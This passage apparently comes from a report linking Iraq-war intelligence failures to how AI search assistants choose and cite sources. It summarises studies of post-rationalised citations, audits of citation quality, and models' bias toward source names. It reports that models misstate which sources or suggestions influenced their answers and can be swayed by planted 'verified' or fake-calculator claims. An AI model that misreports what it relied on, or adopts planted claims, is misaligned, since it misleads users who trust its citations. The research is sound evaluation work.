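The last source described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. His report came through a foreign service that refused to identify him for fear of leaks, and US intelligence never learned who he was. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence of production units on road or rail.

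The Commission did not find that these people were repeating Curveball's story. The CIA's investigations after the war found no connection between Curveball and the Iraqi National Congress, and nothing in the Commission's account shows that the other two got their information from him. US intelligence had no good way to find out whether the unidentified man had. As far as anyone has established, the agencies' sources were independent of one another, and each was wrong.

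The CIA suspected that Curveball lied to gain permanent asylum, and at least one of the others was also seeking asylum. People who want similar things from similar questioners may well invent similar stories, especially if the questioners are known to be worried about hidden weapons. This is a guess about these men, but if it is right, a search for a shared origin might have found nothing suspicious. Somebody also needed to check whether each man was a reliable source.

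At the December meeting, the WINPAC analyst defended Curveball by citing another source as corroboration. The official who had called the meeting later said that without Curveball the case had one other human source, "but not much more".

### A withdrawn report that came back

Defense HUMINT first questioned the source from the Iraqi National Congress in February 2002. Soon afterwards, the CIA's operations directorate and a foreign intelligence service judged him a fabricator, and in May Defense HUMINT issued a fabrication notice. Analysts nevertheless began using his information again in July, and it went into the October Estimate and then into Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

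This happened because Defense HUMINT had sent out the notice but had not recalled the report or attached the notice to the electronic copy. An analyst who opened the report saw no sign of a problem. To avoid using it, the analyst had to remember the notice and recognize that the report came from the source the notice was about, which was not always obvious from the text.

A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings at the CIA, two and three days before Powell's speech, to review the intelligence in the draft. He raised no objection, and later said he had not realized that one of the claims came from the man in the notice. Powell had spent days trying to remove doubtful claims from his speech, but nobody told him about this one.

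In this case, one document contained a competent judgement of the source, but the claim kept circulating in another. Defense HUMINT has since begun to reissue such reports with the warning attached. This alerts readers of the original report but not readers of papers already written from it. The Commission found that the agencies had no system for recording which finished papers and briefings relied on which sources, so nobody could look up what else needed correcting.

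### Niger: one set of forgeries, several messengers

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes three CIA reports, issued between October 2001 and March 2002, of an agreement by Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. All three were based on information from one foreign intelligence service, which the committee did not name. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, the service was widely reported to be Italy's. The table lists the main prewar statements about the uranium and where each came from.

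| Date | Who made the statement | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| October 2001 to March 2002 | CIA, in three reports | Forged documents, through one foreign service |
| February 2002 | DIA | The second of those CIA reports |
| March 2002 | CIA, after a former ambassador's trip | Former officials in Niger |
| September 2002 | British government | Undisclosed British intelligence |
| October 2002 | US agencies, in the Estimate's passage on Niger | Mainly the three CIA reports |
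| November 2002 | A French foreign ministry official | The same forged documents |
| November 2002 | US Navy | Undisclosed |
| January 2003 | President Bush | The British government's statement |

The CIA's second report impressed analysts because it contained the supposed "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons of uranium a year. It also matched a 1999 report that Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican was planning a visit to Niger. But a forger who had heard about a real trip would probably have produced the same match. Analysts at the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted the story from the start, because a French-led consortium controlled Niger's uranium and Iraq would probably have been caught.

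At this stage the CIA knew the evidence was thin. When Vice President Dick Cheney asked about the deal after reading the DIA's paper, the CIA replied that the information came from only one foreign service and lacked crucial details.

In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome copies of the documents themselves, which someone had been trying to sell for 15,000 euros. A State Department analyst was immediately suspicious. One of the accompanying papers described a military campaign by a group of countries, including both Iraq and Iran, against major world powers, and it had the same stamp as the uranium papers. CIA analysts did not ask for copies because they believed they already had the text word for word. Investigators later found a set in a CIA vault, where someone had filed it without passing it on.

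A word-for-word text leaves out the letterhead, stamps and signatures, which contained many of the signs of forgery. The text still contained one mistake, a reference to a meeting on Wednesday, July 7, 2000, which was a Friday. The foreign service may have reproduced the documents faithfully. If it did, the documents strongly supported its reports as citations, even though their content was invented.

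The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspection agency, received the documents in February 2003 and within a month concluded that they were forgeries. The CIA then accepted that its three reports were based on the forgeries, and withdrew the reports in April, after the invasion. The Senate committee found that by July 2004 the agencies had still not published a correction to the Estimate.

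France's statement is the clearest case of a repeated report that looked like a second source. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger and believed it. Anyone counting the countries that reported the attempt would have counted France as confirmation until the following March, when the US learned that the French assessment rested on the same documents.

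In February 2003 the CIA tried to guard against this by asking one foreign service, which the Senate committee did not name, to confirm that its information on Niger had not come from another service. The service replied that the information was of "national origin". Such an assurance is reliable only if the service knows where its own source got the story. The Commission described a wider problem in which allied services shared intelligence but withheld their sources' identities, so several could rely on the same person without knowing it. It considered this sharing one reason Western services seemed so unanimous about Iraq.

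Former ambassador Joseph Wilson's trip to Niger for the CIA, by contrast, produced separate evidence. A former prime minister told him that he knew of no uranium contract, but that in 1999 a businessman had asked him to meet an Iraqi delegation to discuss "expanding commercial relations". He took this to mean uranium and let the matter drop. Most analysts thought Wilson's findings made the CIA's earlier reports more believable, while State Department analysts thought the findings supported their own doubts. The former prime minister's account was some evidence that Iraq had been interested in uranium, but hardly evidence of a signed deal for 500 tons a year. He would have expected to know about such a deal if it had been made in his time.

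The US Navy's report was also apparently separate, but it was weak. It described uranium from Niger stored for Iraq in a warehouse in Benin. An American official who looked inside saw only bales of cotton but had no equipment to detect radiation. Nobody contacted the businessman who had offered to explain the deal.

### What remains disputed

In his State of the Union address in January 2003, Bush said that "the British government has learned" that Iraq had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. Three months earlier, the CIA had persuaded the White House to remove a similar line from another speech, arguing that the evidence was weak and the British had exaggerated it. This time, a CIA official and a White House official agreed to credit the British, whose statement was already public, rather than cite classified American intelligence. Both told the Senate committee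 that they had not discussed whether the information was credible.

The Commission took Bush's sentence to refer to the deal in the forged documents. British officials have not accepted that their claim depended on those documents. According to the Arms Control Association, official British reports from 2003 and 2004 show that foreign ministry and intelligence officials still maintained they had independent, reliable intelligence that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. Britain has not disclosed that intelligence, and the Association thinks, based on the public evidence, that it would not prove the claim.

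The British claim was also narrower than the forged agreement: a country can seek uranium without buying any, so the forgeries don't refute the claim. But the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had tried to get uranium abroad, and by June 2003 the CIA no longer believed there was enough other reporting to conclude that it had. It is still unclear who forged the documents and why. The Senate committee left those questions to the FBI, which was already investigating.

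On balance, the public evidence is against the British claim. Britain may be right that its sources were separate, but outsiders can't trace them, so a careful reader can't count the claim as independent confirmation or dismiss it as another copy of the forgeries.

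## How an AI answer selects its sources and attaches citations

In both Iraq cases, someone early in the chain had information that people further along needed, such as the notice about a fabricator or the stamps on the forged papers. An AI system that answers questions from web pages also loses information at each handover, but the handovers take seconds and usually nobody watches them. The stroke claim, which the hospital's web editor copied from a press release, shows where this happens.

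### From the question to the link

When a user asks whether a drug prevents strokes, the model turns the question into one or more search queries. These queries state the subject but seldom specify how strong the evidence should be or who should have gathered it, so the search usually begins without a standard for the source or the claim.

The search engine looks up the query in its index, a store of pages it collected earlier. Experimental systems often divide these pages into short passages. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used passages of about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Short passages make it easier to find the relevant part of a long page, but they also separate a claim from its context. If the hospital's page starts with the stroke claim and ends with "adapted from a press release", the two will probably fall into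 different passages, and the search may return only the one with the claim.

The engine then ranks the passages. Khan and Bhuyan used a formula called BM25, which gives a passage a higher score for containing the query's words, especially rare ones. Other systems compare meanings. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the University of Iceland that answers questions about the European Union. A language model converts the question and every stored article into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then picks the articles whose lists are closest to the question's.

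Both methods measure how closely a passage resembles the question. The hospital's page and a large trial that found no benefit may resemble it equally closely, and neither score accounts for how often the hospital has been right. Commercial search engines use further signals, some of which may reflect a site's standing, but the companies do not disclose the details and users don't see the scores.

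Next, the system copies the best-ranked passages into the model's prompt. In *VeriCite*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave their models five passages, each with a number, a title and the text. Their template leaves out the publisher, author, date, web address and ranking score. With that prompt, a model can't prefer a hospital to an online shop unless the title or text reveals which is which. Including web addresses helps the model identify the source, but its only information about a site's past accuracy still comes from training.

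The model writes the answer from the passages and from what it learned in training. It may drop a condition, such as a restriction to patients who have already had one stroke. It adds a number after each sentence, and software turns the number into a link. If one of the passages described a trial that found no benefit, and the model used the hospital's claim instead, the link doesn't show that choice.

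Developers can ask a model to be selective about its sources, but this may have little effect. When Einarsson and colleagues added a list of trusted websites to the prompt of a system that searched the open web, the share of citations to those sites rose only from 12% to 21%. The system never cited Iceland's public broadcaster, the country's most widely used news source, in its answers to 287 questions about Iceland and the EU.

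### Whether the page influenced the sentence

Researchers often call a citation "correct" if the page supports the sentence, which is the same as citation support. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, argued that a citation should also be "faithful", meaning that the system retrieved the page, the page supports the sentence, and the page had a causal effect on what the model wrote. Other researchers use "faithful" for support alone, so it helps to check which meaning a paper uses.

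Wallat and colleagues give the example of the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The system retrieves one page stating that Berlin is the capital and another praising Berlin's nightlife. The model can answer "Berlin" from its training alone. If it does so and then cites the first page because that page supports the answer, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it instead cites the nightlife page because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is neither correct nor faithful. They call both cases post-rationalisation.

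Whether the model's claim depended on the cited page hardly matters to someone who only wants to know the capital of Germany, but it matters more for the stroke claim. If the model made that claim only because of the hospital's page, its agreement with the hospital adds no evidence. If the model would have made the claim anyway, the reader might have two pieces of evidence, unless the model's training data included the same press release.

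Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations in their 2024 experiment were post-rationalised. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in 2026, replacing the large model of the original, Command R+, with a much smaller one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It works like this:

1. The model answers a question from five numbered passages and ends every sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one of its sentences and paste them onto the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence.
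3. They ask the same question again and see whether the citation moves to the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in its prompt.

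The citation moved for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of sentences across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a fourth set based on other web pages. These rates are much lower than 57%, but the two experiments differ in the model, in how the researchers chose the words to plant, and in scoring. According to Khan and Bhuyan, the original experiment counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared. Nobody has shown which difference matters most, so the lower rates don't prove that models have improved.

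As a control, Khan and Bhuyan also measured how often the model cites the same passage when nobody has planted anything. For the figures above, that rate is zero by design. In another version of the test, they planted words in passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Without the planted words, 100% of answers cited the passage somewhere. With them, between 79% and 90% of the new answers did, so the high rate is not evidence that the planted words attracted the citations.

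The test can err in both directions. Once the episode summary contains "Heath Ledger plays the", a generous reader might say it gives the sentence some support. The test will also fail to detect that a model is answering from memory if its citation stays on the right page throughout.

Training search agents with rewards for correct final answers doesn't seem to make their citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan ran the test on three agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same Qwen model. None cited clearly more faithfully than the original model, though the samples were too small to detect a change of less than about seven percentage points.

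A more direct test of whether information influenced an answer is to remove it and ask again. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, did this with eleven leading models. They gave each model a question with a user's suggested answer and told it to finish by naming whatever its answer relied on. They then asked four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer the first time but at most once in the four repeats.

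Nine of the eleven models acknowledged influential user suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 55%, but when a suggestion had made no difference, GPT-5 mini still credited it 65% of the time and GPT-5.5 23% of the time. Models may report their use of web pages more accurately, but these results are a reason not to treat a current model's account of what it relied on as a reliable record.

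Models can learn to report more accurately what influenced them. Zhou and colleagues trained four small open models on examples labelled by the same removal test, including some with retrieved passages. The models then scored between 85% and 90% on a measure of this ability, where guessing scores 50%.

### What happens inside a model when it cites

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal workings of one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and ran each question twice. In one run the prompt included a document with the answer, and in the other an irrelevant document. The instructions were to cite the document only if it was relevant. After the model had written the answer, it could open a bracket for a citation or end the sentence with a full stop.

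The researchers then copied the numbers that one internal component produced in the first run into the second run, a technique called activation patching. If the model now leaned towards the bracket, that component had something to do with citing. They measured the effect as:

score = (patched − irrelevant) ÷ (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term measures how strongly the model favors the bracket over the full stop in one of three runs: the patched run, the run with the irrelevant document, or the run with the relevant one. A score of 0 means that the copied numbers had no effect, and a score of 1 means that they fully restored the citation.

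No single component determines whether the model cites a source. Disrupting one component removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but individual components could typically restore only 10% to 30% of it. The process starts early in the model's processing, when it detects that a name such as "Uganda" appears in both the document and the question. Copying the model's internal numbers at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded the same in both runs.

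The model's internal state at the answer word, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on citing, although one would expect it to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss concluded that citing depends heavily on shallow cues such as matching names. They also found that strengthening the components involved in citing by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with a negligible effect on whether the answers were correct.

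However, the experiment made name-matching unusually effective because the irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so checking for the name "Uganda" was enough to identify the relevant ones. A harder test would use documents that name Uganda but leave out its capital. The researchers also did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they could not show that answering and citing are separate processes. They tested only one small model, with one document at a time, and larger models may cite differently. If the finding holds more widely, an AI could cite a page that repeatedly names the drug even if the page has no evidence about strokes.

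### Checking support automatically

Some systems check each sentence of an answer against its cited page before showing the answer to the user. They usually use an entailment model, which estimates whether the sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the cited passage (the premise).

VeriCite, the system that Qian and colleagues built, uses such a model twice:

1. The language model writes a draft with citations. The entailment model compares each sentence with the passages it cites, and the system deletes sentences that don't follow from them.
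2. The language model goes through the passages one at a time, decides whether each is useful, and writes a short answer from each useful one. The entailment model checks these sentences too, and the system attaches the passage's number to those that pass.
3. The language model merges the surviving sentences into one answer and keeps their citations.

If the hospital's page restricts the claim to patients who have already had a stroke, a good entailment model should reject a sentence that drops the restriction. But like the "according to" test, the model doesn't check whether the page is correct, so if the page says without restriction that the drug halves the risk of stroke, the sentence passes.

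Qian and colleagues removed the check and tested Llama 3 on a set of factual questions with known answers. The citation score, which combines how many sentences have adequate support with how many citations contribute to it, fell from 77.7 to 68.9 out of 100. The score for correct answers barely changed, from 41.63 to 41.59, so the check improved the citations with almost no effect on the accuracy of the answers. The improvement may be somewhat smaller than it appears, because the check and the benchmark's citation scores both rely on entailment models, which may make similar mistakes.

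*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) reports that requiring models to cite single sentences instead of longer passages lowered the quality of their citations, most of all for the largest models, while the correctness of their answers stayed stable. A benchmark's choice of citation length can therefore change which model looks best at citing.

### Three scores for 761,495 citations

Seo and colleagues published a broad audit called CiteTrace in May 2026. They took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, covering subjects such as medicine, law and home improvement, where good answers take expertise and companies have an interest in what people believe. Over 15 days in March and April, they put every question to ten models from five companies, using the same neutral prompt. The models returned about 1.27 million citations. The researchers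 downloaded the pages they could reach and removed unusable cases, which left 761,495 citations to evaluate.

Each citation got three scores from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure:

- **Alignment** is whether the page's purpose fits the kind of question. A promotional page scores 1 for a factual question.
- **Suitability** is whether the type of publisher fits the subject. On medical subjects, official institutions and research papers score 5, news outlets 3, companies 2, and blogs and forums 1. On programming, forums score 5.
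- **Fidelity** is citation support.

The language model gpt-4o-mini made the classifications on which the scores are based. Seo and colleagues compared its classifications with the majority view of three people on 200 samples for each of its five tasks, and the two matched between 83% and 91% of the time. Expert panels also rated the tables that assign the alignment and suitability scores, and their ratings were close to the tables' values.

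Of all citations, 30.6% failed on fidelity, 27.1% on suitability and 5.1% on alignment. Most of the fidelity failures were citations where the judge could not find the claim anywhere in the page (24.5% of all citations). Some serious faults still pass, because a page that argues the opposite of the sentence scores 3 for fidelity and a sentence that exaggerates its page scores 4. Only 61.2% of citations had full support.

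The judge can also be too strict. In one published example, gpt-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and linked to estimates by the US Centers for Disease Control. Seo and colleagues mark the figure as fabricated because it doesn't appear on the page. But the page gives 921,000 deaths among 146.6 million infections, a death rate of about 0.6%, from which the 99.4% follows. The sentence would probably count as supported under the test by Rashkin and colleagues, which allows such inferences.

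| Model | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures | Citations to official institutions | Answers with at least one failure of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 12.8% | 71.3% |
| claude-sonnet-4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 11.8% | 89.5% |
| sonar-reasoning-pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 13.3% | 79.2% |
| gemini-3-flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 13.3% | 82.7% |
| gemini-3.1-pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 12.3% | 94.0% |
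| sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% | 15.8% | 94.0% |
| grok-4.1-fast, non-reasoning | 40.5% | 24.8% | 19.8% | 95.0% |
| gpt-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 41.8% | 84.7% |
| grok-4.1-fast, reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 19.3% | 96.1% |
| gpt-5-mini | 44.8% | 14.2% | 31.2% | 89.7% |

The sharpest contrast is between gpt-5 and claude-haiku. OpenAI's gpt-5 mostly cited suitable publishers: 42% of its citations went to official institutions and only 5% to blogs and social media. But the pages it cited often didn't support its sentences. Anthropic's claude-haiku rarely had that problem, but 32% of its citations went to blogs and social media. When asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, it closely matched the wording of its source, a fitness app's blog. That citation scored 5 for fidelity and 1 for suitability.

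Some of this contrast may come from how Seo and colleagues extracted the claims. For OpenAI's models, they treated the two sentences before each link as the claim, so a link could be marked down for a sentence it was never meant to support. For Anthropic's models, they list a field called "cited_text", which in Anthropic's system holds a passage from the cited page. If they compared that passage with the page, it would nearly always match. However, they describe the extracted text as part of the answer, so they may have avoided this mistake. Extraction can't explain the whole contrast, because they treated Perplexity's sonar-reasoning-pro the same way as OpenAI's models, and its fidelity failure rate was only 18.0%.

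### Why the company matters more than the model

Which company made a model predicted its scores much better than the model's size did. The company accounted for 88% of the variation among the ten models' average scores in fidelity, and 96% in both suitability and alignment. However, differences between models make up less than a tenth of the variation from one citation to the next.

Models from the same company share a search engine, which is the most likely explanation for the pattern in suitability. The results for Perplexity's two models fit this explanation. The model that reasons before answering had about half as many fidelity failures as the other, but slightly more suitability failures. Reasoning may have helped it describe its pages correctly without helping it find better ones. But the two versions of xAI's Grok showed no such benefit. Seo and colleagues couldn't hold the retrieved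 pages fixed and test the models alone because the search engines are closed to outsiders.

Seo and colleagues base their finding that the three kinds of failure occur independently on how often all three occur together. If the failures were unrelated, this would happen in 5.1% × 30.6% × 27.1% of citations, or about 0.42%. The team counted 3,174 such citations, which is also 0.42%.

That match could occur even if two of the scores were related, but the other published shares make it possible to check. About 6.6% of citations fail on both fidelity and suitability, compared with the 8.3% expected if the two failures were independent. So a citation that lacks support is, if anything, slightly less likely than others to come from an unsuitable publisher. This fits the contrast between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It also means that a support checker such as VeriCite's would leave most unsuitable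 sources in place.

The more links an answer has, the more likely it is that at least one fails. Depending on the model, between 71.3% and 96.1% of answers with citations had at least one citation that failed on at least one score. Seo and colleagues report the top of this range as 96% in some places and 90% in others, but their results for each model support 96%. They also describe the figures as the share of "users" affected, although they counted answers. A person who asks several questions would encounter such citations more often.

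The figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because just over half of all citations fail on at least one score and the models averaged between 5 and 13 citations per answer. Few answers would therefore have no failures. An answer can still be correct when a citation fails. For example, xAI's model correctly described the design of an image-recognition program but linked to a tutorial that contained none of those details.

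### What the scores leave out

Suitability depends on the type of publisher, not on its record. On a medical subject, a research paper by a known fraudster would score 5, and a blog by a doctor who has been right for twenty years would score 1. An intelligence officer grading a source from A to F would start with its record. The score also doesn't distinguish human-written pages from AI-written ones.

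Some of the results also reflect how the table of values was set. Suitability failed for 38.3% of citations to medical, legal and financial pages, compared with 21.1% elsewhere, but the table is stricter on those subjects. Seo and colleagues regard their failure rates as lower bounds because forums and blogs often blocked their downloads. But they also lost many PDF files, mostly research papers and official documents, so the true rate of suitability failures could be higher or lower than the reported one.

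None of the three scores measures whether the claim is true. If the hospital were an accredited non-profit, which would count as an official institution, its page would score 5 on all three. The page exists to inform, comes from a suitable type of publisher, and contains the sentence that the model wrote. It would get the same scores even if the small study got its result by chance.

To check whether cited claims are true, an audit needs known answers or people who can judge the subject. In the 2022 GopherCite experiment, raters judged separately whether a claim was true and whether the cited evidence supported it. Qian and colleagues compared answers with reference answers. The audit by Einarsson and colleagues was closer to everyday use. Before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on reopening EU accession talks, five experts rated the quality of AI answers about the EU and, as a separate task,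 flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

The experts flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web search answers they reviewed (35%), nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Good writing and a close fit to the question did not indicate whether the sources in these answers were sound. Because the experts knew the Icelandic media, they could judge particular websites, which isn't possible with a table of publisher types. They flagged sources, not individual claims, so the 35% is not a rate of false statements.

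### Is misattribution a receding problem?

Einarsson and colleagues argue that invented and mismatched citations are becoming less common as models improve, but that models do not get better at choosing trustworthy sources with scale. They therefore focus on the sources. They base the first claim on other people's studies rather than their own measurements.

Older audits are hard to compare with CiteTrace. Seo and colleagues mention a 2023 study of AI search engines by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, which found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of statements. *CiteFix*, by Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, mentions a citation accuracy of about 74% for popular AI search engines. That number appears to come from the same 2023 study, which also measured how many individual citations supported their sentences, so the two figures are probably not independent. CiteTrace's 61.2%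 for full support lies between them, but the questions, definitions and judges all differ, so the figures can't be used to tell whether citations have improved or worsened.

The differences between models within CiteTrace are more informative, because all ten models answered the same questions in the same two weeks. If Anthropic's failure rate of about 13% is accurate, frequent misattribution was avoidable with the technology of early 2026. Rates above 40% for OpenAI and xAI suggest that it remained common in some models, even if the judge was too strict. Models released since then may do better.

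The evidence for the other half of the argument is stronger. In CiteTrace, using a larger model or one that reasons longer made little difference to suitability, except that gpt-5's failure rate was about six points lower than gpt-5-mini's. In Iceland, experts objected to sources in a third of the web answers, although the system used some of the best models available for Icelandic.

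## How the name of a source sways a model's judgement of a claim

Suppose a search about a stroke drug returns two pages that disagree. A hospital's page claims that the drug halves the risk of stroke, and a medical journal reports a large trial that found no benefit. The model writing the answer has the pages' content, their publishers' names, and whatever it learned about the drug in training, and a careful reader would use all three.

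Researchers were slow to study the effect of the publisher's name. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) describes experiments from 2022 to 2024 in which models tended to favour the passage that was most relevant to the question, agreed with their training, appeared most often, or was written by a language model. In 2024, Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein studied which evidence convinces models, but they examined its relevance and style, not who had supplied it.

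### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster and colleagues built conflicts between claims in which only the source could affect a model's judgement. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities, each described in a table, and made copies of the tables with one value changed, such as a person's nationality. The new value was as plausible as the old one, and no model could have learned either in training. This produced 7,440 conflicting pairs. They also invented the sources: government agencies, local newspapers, private individuals, and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505.

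Thirteen open models first saw each pair without sources and chose between the two values, A and B. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each option, then added the sources and measured the change:

source preference = probability of A with sources − probability of A without sources

If a model gives A 50% at first, and 60% when A is attributed to a government agency and B to a private individual, it favours the agency by 10 percentage points. The researchers ran every test with the tables in both orders, because many models lean towards the first or the second option.

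All 13 models favoured a table with any source over one marked "No source available". They generally preferred government agencies, then newspapers, over individuals and social media users. Newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers were also preferred, but a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. The strength of the preference depended on the alternative. For Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, a government label added about 30 points against a table with no source, but only 3 points against one from a social media user.

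These preferences are not errors in themselves. The two values were equally plausible, so under Bayes' rule even a small difference in reliability should make one more probable than the other. A civil registry is probably more reliable about someone's date of birth than a stranger online. The experiment can't show whether a model would stick with the registry against good evidence, because it included no other evidence.

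Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor substitute for this kind of test. When Schuster and colleagues asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the answer contradicted the model's earlier behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons.

### Repetition beats rank

The researchers then added a third table, so that two social media users gave one value and a government agency gave the other. All 13 models now favoured the social media users' value, with an average shift of 34 points. That could be reasonable, since two independent findings of the same value are better evidence than one.

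But when the researchers put both users' names above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favored the government. When they showed one user's table twice, the shift was 30 points. So the models were responding mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. This resembles the Curveball case on a smaller scale, where a hundred reports from one man felt like confirmation.

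Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original order. Further training worked better, and combining it with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition in Gemma-3-4B by more than three-quarters.

### "My calculator showed 137"

Outside such experiments, a model usually leans towards or against a claim before it reads a source. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) measured this by giving nine models arithmetic problems such as 4 × 28 + 15 and recording the probability each model assigned to various answers. They then supplied an answer, such as 137 instead of the correct 127, and varied its apparent source.

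All nine models adopted a wrong answer more often when it came from a tool than when a user stated it. The tool's name had little effect, but the user's wording had a substantial one. "My calculator showed 137" persuaded every model more often than "I believe the answer is 137", with a median gap of about 18 percentage points. Trusting a calculator over a hunch is sensible, but the models had only the user's word that there was a calculator, and anyone who can write text that a model reads can make the same claim.

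Kawada and Kellis describe the effect with a modified version of Bayes' rule, written in logarithms so that multiplying becomes adding:

log odds after = *w* × log odds before + push from the evidence

Bayes' rule sets *w* to 1, which counts the model's earlier view in full. In the nine models, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model considers 127 nine times as likely as 137, and a source with a likelihood ratio of 4 reports 137. If those are the only two candidates, 127 is still more likely under Bayes' rule, with odds of 9 to 4, or a probability of 69%. With a *w* of 0.4, the original odds of 9 to 1 shrink to about 2.4 to 1, and the source's report makes 137 more likely, with a probability of 62%.

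In every model, *w* was lower for tool outputs than for user statements. For Gemma-4-E4B it fell from 0.60 to zero, so the model's earlier preference between the two answers had no effect when the report came from a tool. Attributing a report to a tool instead of a user therefore gave the report more weight and the model's earlier preference less.

A model's earlier view still affected which errors it accepted. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time and comparable wrong answers only 6% of the time. If this carries over to web search, models will be least likely to reject pages that repeat a popular misconception, because they may have learned the same misconception in training.

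Bronder (2026), *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, ran a small test on a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, and found no sign that it gave tool results special authority. The model had to give the colour code of a made-up item or abstain. It adopted a planted wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the code came in a tool result, and in all 60 when it came in ordinary text that the prompt had announced in advance. Both rates were so close to the maximum that the test could hardly have detected an advantage for tools. The model also had no other evidence about the item, so following the record was fairly reasonable. In an earlier round, however, the model still adopted the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials when Bronder wrapped the tool result in extra information that marked it as "unchecked", compared with 14 of 24 without the wrapper.

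### Checks that models can make but don't use

Models can often judge the content of a claim when asked, but the judgement may not affect their answer. Kawada and Kellis asked twelve models whether a proposed solution to a logic puzzle was valid, then asked them to solve the same puzzle with the proposal in view. The models adopted between 93% and 100% of the solutions they had just rejected.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found a similar gap with statistics. Six models read a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source gave a margin of error far too narrow for its sample of 2,400. When asked to review that claim alone, all six identified the flaw at least 95% of the time, though they did much worse on a subtler flaw in a marketing example. In the thread, impossible statistics still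 gave a source about 74% of the extra influence that valid ones did. Some models wrote in their reasoning that the figures looked wrong but relied on the source anyway.

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting models to check the statistics produces only blanket scepticism, because trust in valid figures falls too. But their results show that some models do distinguish impossible figures from valid ones, though far from perfectly. They measured reliance on a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the source in question). With an instruction to verify the statistics, Claude Opus 4.5's reliance fell by 0.24 when the figures were impossible and by only 0.05 when they were valid.

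### The errors behind A5 and E1

Considering a source's name when judging a claim is often sound reasoning. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave models research papers with equivalent content but different journal names. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but 19% of the time for computer vision papers. A good grader would also rate a journal's reliability differently for different subjects.

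A model can go wrong when it judges a claim only by the name of its source. Suppose the claim about the stroke drug comes from a health agency with an excellent record, but three large trials in the same search results found no benefit. The grade is A5. An answer that repeats the agency's claim and leaves out the trials reflects the source's reliability (the A) but ignores the evidence against the claim (the 5).

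Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, came close to testing this error. They asked eight models trivia questions, then added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. In seven of the models, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers. In the five open models, a "verified" source overturned more answers than a hedged suggestion did. Some of the original answers may have been shaky, and a model should give those up more readily. But the note didn't name the source or give its track record, so an intelligence officer would have graded the source F for reliability. The models treated the word "verified" as if it justified an A. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in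 LLM Sycophancy*, report a similar pattern in three small models. Wrong medical hints misled these models more often when the person giving the hint had greater supposed expertise.

The opposite error is to reject a credible claim because its source is unreliable. Suppose an online shop with a history of false advertising reports that the drug brings no benefit to patients under 50, and two independent trials confirm it. The grade is E1, where E rates the shop's reliability and 1 rates the claim's credibility. A model that drops the claim because a shop made it ignores the credibility grade. It should keep the claim and cite the trials.

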